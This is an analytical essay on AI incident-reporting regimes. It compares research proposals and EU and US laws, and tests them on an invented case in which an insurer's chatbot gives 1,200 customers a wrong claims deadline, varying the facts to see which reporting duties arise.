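*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper for CSET, proposes a much wider duty. Companies would have to report incidents and near misses, with no minimum level of harm. Reporting would be voluntary for unsafe conditions that have not yet produced an event. The proposal builds on *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), which combined mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

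The 2025 proposal lists seven factors that affect severity:

- whether the harm can be put right
- how badly it affected each person
- whether it fell more heavily on some groups
- how many people it affected
- how long it lasted
- how often it occurred
- whether people could challenge, correct or opt out of the system's output

Dixon and Frase do not combine these into a score, so a company can use their list to decide what to record but not to judge how serious the result is. They would have an independent agency, modelled on the US body that investigates transport accidents, find some of the missing facts. The agency could examine how much people had trusted the system, which is often the hardest thing to establish about a false output.

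Sidhu and colleagues focus on the report itself. Their first principle is that reporting should be iterative, with an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under one reference number. An initial report should require only the information a company can reasonably know, and the company should mark entries as known, estimated or unknown. Questions should be precise, and answers should be in a format software can analyse.

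Their template applies these principles by having companies first describe what the system did, without explaining why, and only later list suspected causes. That order is useful for false outputs, because a company that begins by writing "the model hallucinated" may never check whether the model was repeating an old document.

### Objections to wider reporting

The most common objection is that authorities would be overwhelmed. Suppose 500 companies each have 20 cases a month in which a chatbot's wrong answer costs a customer a small refund. Reading those 10,000 reports at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours a month, which is the work of about 16 full-time officials, not counting any investigation.

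Dixon and Frase accept that too broad a scope can overwhelm a reporting system, so they exclude general risks and unsafe conditions. A supporter of a US federal database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, suggested a narrower duty, with mandatory reports for events such as deaths and infrastructure disruption, and voluntary ones for near misses and operational failures. But companies may not volunteer their small errors, and small errors with a shared cause are the ones an authority is least likely to find by itself. A better compromise would be for each of the 500 companies to send a monthly summary that groups losses by cause, and to report only the serious cases separately.

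Numeric thresholds create a different problem, because companies can keep their counts below them. If a report is due once 1,000 customers have lost money, a company that has found 990 has an incentive to stop looking. A company that has found 1,200 could describe one fault as four, with 300 victims each.

Using several thresholds helps because a company that stays below one may still exceed another. Adding together incidents with the same cause also helps. While the facts are uncertain, Gomez and colleagues would judge how permanent a harm is by the worst estimate consistent with the evidence. Regulators could apply the same rule to the number of victims, so that a company would gain nothing by leaving its search for victims unfinished. A company could still define a cause too narrowly, and an authority would discover this only by inspecting the records.

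Small firms can fairly complain about the burden of reporting. Dixon and Frase want technical documents that describe the model and its training data, which a shop that rents a chatbot cannot write. The template by Sidhu and colleagues is more realistic, since it requires the model's name and version but not its architecture. Percentage thresholds can also be harsh on small firms, because 10% of clients may be 100,000 people at a bank but only 20 at a small broker. It would be reasonable to excuse small firms from reporting minor losses, but not deaths or serious injuries, because a dangerous answer is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company.

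### An invented case: the wrong claims deadline

In this invented case, an insurer builds a customer chatbot on a licensed model. Over nine days, the chatbot tells 1,200 customers in three EU countries that they have 90 days to file a claim, when the limit is 30 days. Sixty of them file late and lose €900 each, or €54,000 in all.

The following timeline is also invented. The false answers begin on 1 March. A support worker reads a complaint about them on 6 March, and the insurer corrects the chatbot on 9 March but does not contact anyone who already received the wrong answer. At that point, all 1,200 customers still have at least two weeks left to file. The insurer refuses the first late claim on 2 April, and on 8 April that customer sends a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

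To establish what the chatbot said and to whom, the insurer should save the conversations, the chatbot's instructions and its source documents before changing anything. It then has to search for every answer about deadlines, including "three months" and "until the end of May", which a search for "90 days" would miss. Matching the conversations to claims records will show who filed late, but not who discovered the real deadline too late and never filed, so the count of 60 may be too low.

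To find the cause, the insurer needs both the stored conversation and the text that the system retrieved and passed to the model before each answer.

| Cause | What the records would show | Who should fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated source document | The system retrieved old policy terms that gave 90 days | The insurer |
| Failed retrieval | The right document existed, but the system retrieved nothing or the terms of another policy | Whoever built the search system, here the insurer |
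| Invention by the model | The model received the 30-day limit, or no limit at all, and answered 90 | The insurer, with the model's developer |
| Ambiguous question | The customer asked "how long do I have?" and got the correct deadline for an appeal | The insurer, by making the chatbot ask which deadline the customer means |

The pattern of errors is also a clue to the cause. If every answer about deadlines became wrong on 1 March, something probably changed that day, whereas if wrong answers were scattered among correct ones, the model more likely made them up. In this case, an employee had uploaded old policy terms on 1 March alongside the current ones, and the model repeated the old terms because the search system kept retrieving them.

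To measure the harm, the insurer should record how many people the chatbot misinformed (1,200), how many of them lost money (60) and how much they lost in total (€54,000). It should also estimate how many would have filed late anyway. If 1% of customers normally file late, that accounts for 12 of the 1,200, which leaves 48 people and €43,200 attributable to the chatbot.

The insurer set the deadline itself, so it can fix all of this by accepting the late claims. The harm would then be minor on the MIT scale, meaning limited and easily remedied. If the insurer refuses to pay, the harm is arguably substantial, one level higher. The difference is larger on an older scale on the AI Incident Database, where the harm would go from "negligible" for an easily remedied expense to "moderate" if the loss materially affected the customers' finances, but it would not be severe on either scale.

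**Duties depend on each party's role.** The insurer is both provider and deployer of the chatbot. It has to check its reporting duties as a financial firm and deal with its customers' losses. The model's developer has a separate duty to report serious incidents, but it doesn't know about this one. No reporting law clearly requires the insurer to tell the developer, though their contract might. The customers have no duty to report.

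One criterion is when the company became aware of the incident. The insurer knew about the false answers on 6 March, when the support worker read the complaint, but it could not connect them to a loss until the screenshot arrived on 8 April. A duty that runs from awareness of a serious incident would therefore start no earlier than 8 April. The 6 March date is much more damaging for liability, because the insurer then had weeks in which an email to 1,200 people could have prevented nearly every loss.

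**Record the reasons.** Even if the insurer decides not to report, it should keep a note of the facts, the laws it considered, who made the decision and what new information would change it. The template by Sidhu and colleagues would cover most of the facts:

| Field | Entry | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 March | Known |
| Detection date | 6 March | Known |
| End date | 9 March | Known |
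| Users affected | 1,200 misinformed, at least 60 of whom lost money | Estimated |
| Economic damage | €54,000 | Estimated |
| Suspected causes | Old document; nobody checked the upload | Known |

The template defines the end date too narrowly, as the day the system returned to normal. By that definition, the incident ended on 9 March, more than three weeks before the insurer refused the first late claim. A form for false outputs needs a second end date, the day people stopped relying on the answer. In this case, that could be as late as June, when the last of the supposed 90-day periods ran out.

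### The outcome under each law

| Law | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not reportable | Answering questions about claims is not a high-risk use |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not reportable by the developer | Lost money alone is doubtful as serious harm to property |
| DORA | Probably not reportable | The error lasted over 24 hours and affected three countries, but no system's security failed |
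| GDPR | Not reportable | Nobody lost, altered or disclosed personal data |
| California and New York | Not reportable | The loss is far below $1 billion, and the model did nothing on the states' lists |
| Consumer and contract law | No report, but the insurer would probably have to pay | The chatbot's answer counts as the insurer's own |

The event comes closest to being reportable under DORA, the EU law on technology failures in finance. It meets two of the law's numerical thresholds. If the employee had overwritten the current terms instead of adding the old ones beside them, a regulator could have argued that the insurer's stored data had been compromised.

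The event is therefore an incident that the insurer should correct and pay for, but probably does not have to report. That seems reasonable for €54,000, provided the customers get their money back. If they don't, no authority is likely to hear about it unless one of them complains.

The researchers' proposals lead to other outcomes. Under Dixon and Frase's proposal, the insurer would have to report the event, because people lost money and the proposal sets no minimum. Under the criteria by Gomez and colleagues, the loss falls short of level 4, but a later step requires escalation if harm is confirmed in two or more countries. If the 60 customers live in more than one country, the criteria, read literally, would call for international coordination over an old document on an insurer's server. That conflicts with the framework's stated purpose, since the insurer can solve the problem alone.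 A minimum severity for cross-border harm would remove the conflict.

### Changing one fact at a time

**A customer is hospitalised.** Suppose the policy covers medical treatment and requires customers to file a claim before treatment begins. One customer, told she has 90 days to file, puts off filing and therefore her treatment. Her condition worsens and she spends four nights in hospital.

Four nights in hospital would probably count as serious harm to health under Article 55, so the model's developer, if it signed the Code of Practice, would have 15 days to report after learning that its model was involved. It could object that the insurer's document caused the harm and that the model only repeated it. That is a good argument about who should pay, but a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough for a report, so the developer would be wise to file one and explain the document's role.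 It could not make this objection if the model had invented the 90 days.

The insurer still has nothing to report under Article 73, because its chatbot is not a high-risk system. The only company that probably has a duty to report therefore doesn't know about the patient. One hospital stay matters more here than the €54,000 loss because the duty to report depends first on the type of harm, and it is unclear whether financial loss of any size counts.

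If the system were a high-risk patient-triage tool and nothing else changed, Article 73 would cover it. The outcome would still be the same, because the customers would have lost only money.

A triage tool would be more likely to make the same mistake about medical care. Suppose it tells patients they can wait 90 days for an examination they need within 30, and one ends up in hospital as a result. That is serious harm to health, so once Article 73 applies to the tool, probably from December 2027, the provider would have 15 days to report it. If the tool is also a medical device, device law would govern reporting instead and could require a report even for a near miss.

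**The same error appears at 40 other companies using the model.** The insurer's old document cannot explain these errors, because the other companies never had it. The likely cause is now the model or another component that all 41 companies share. If each company had as many victims as the insurer, 49,200 people would have received a false deadline, 2,460 would have lost money, and the total loss would be €2,214,000.

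It is still doubtful that Article 55 applies, because even with the larger total, lost money may not count as harm to property. But the larger total makes the harm much harder to dismiss as trivial, and a cautious developer would report it. Each financial firm would still assess its own part under DORA, which combines repeated incidents within a firm but not across 41 firms.

Gomez and colleagues designed their question about patterns for this variation. They would assess incidents together if the incidents share a technical cause, such as the same model, and occur within about 30 days of each other. The window is 60 days for incidents involving similar ways of using AI and 90 days for those involving similar behaviour in different models. The combined loss might reach level 4 even if no single company's loss would.

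But thirty days is too short for this kind of error. The insurer's first late claim arrived a month after the false answers began, and other companies might take longer to notice. The paper acknowledges that a window can close before evidence links the incidents, as happened with a Russian influence campaign that investigators pieced together months or years later. It would be better to start counting when someone discovers the shared cause.

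Somebody also has to discover the problem. The insurer would probably blame its own documents first. The developer could find the pattern only if several companies complained, or if it tested the model on deadline questions after the first complaint. The insurer should therefore tell the developer at once.

**The insurer catches the error before anyone relies on it.** On 9 March it corrects the chatbot and emails the correct deadline to all 1,200 customers, and everyone files in time.

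The insurer now owes no compensation, but the decision on reporting is the same as before. None of the laws in the table requires a report, just as none did when 60 people lost money. The proposal by Dixon and Frase would require the insurer to report this version too, because it covers any near miss in which someone intercepts the harm. Gomez and colleagues would call for no action, because they propose alerts about near misses only when the harm would have been severe and the same fault could affect other developers or countries.

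Taking no action seems right here because the deadline came from an old document on one insurer's server. If the model had made up the deadline, a report of the near miss could have warned the other 40 companies while their customers still had time to file.
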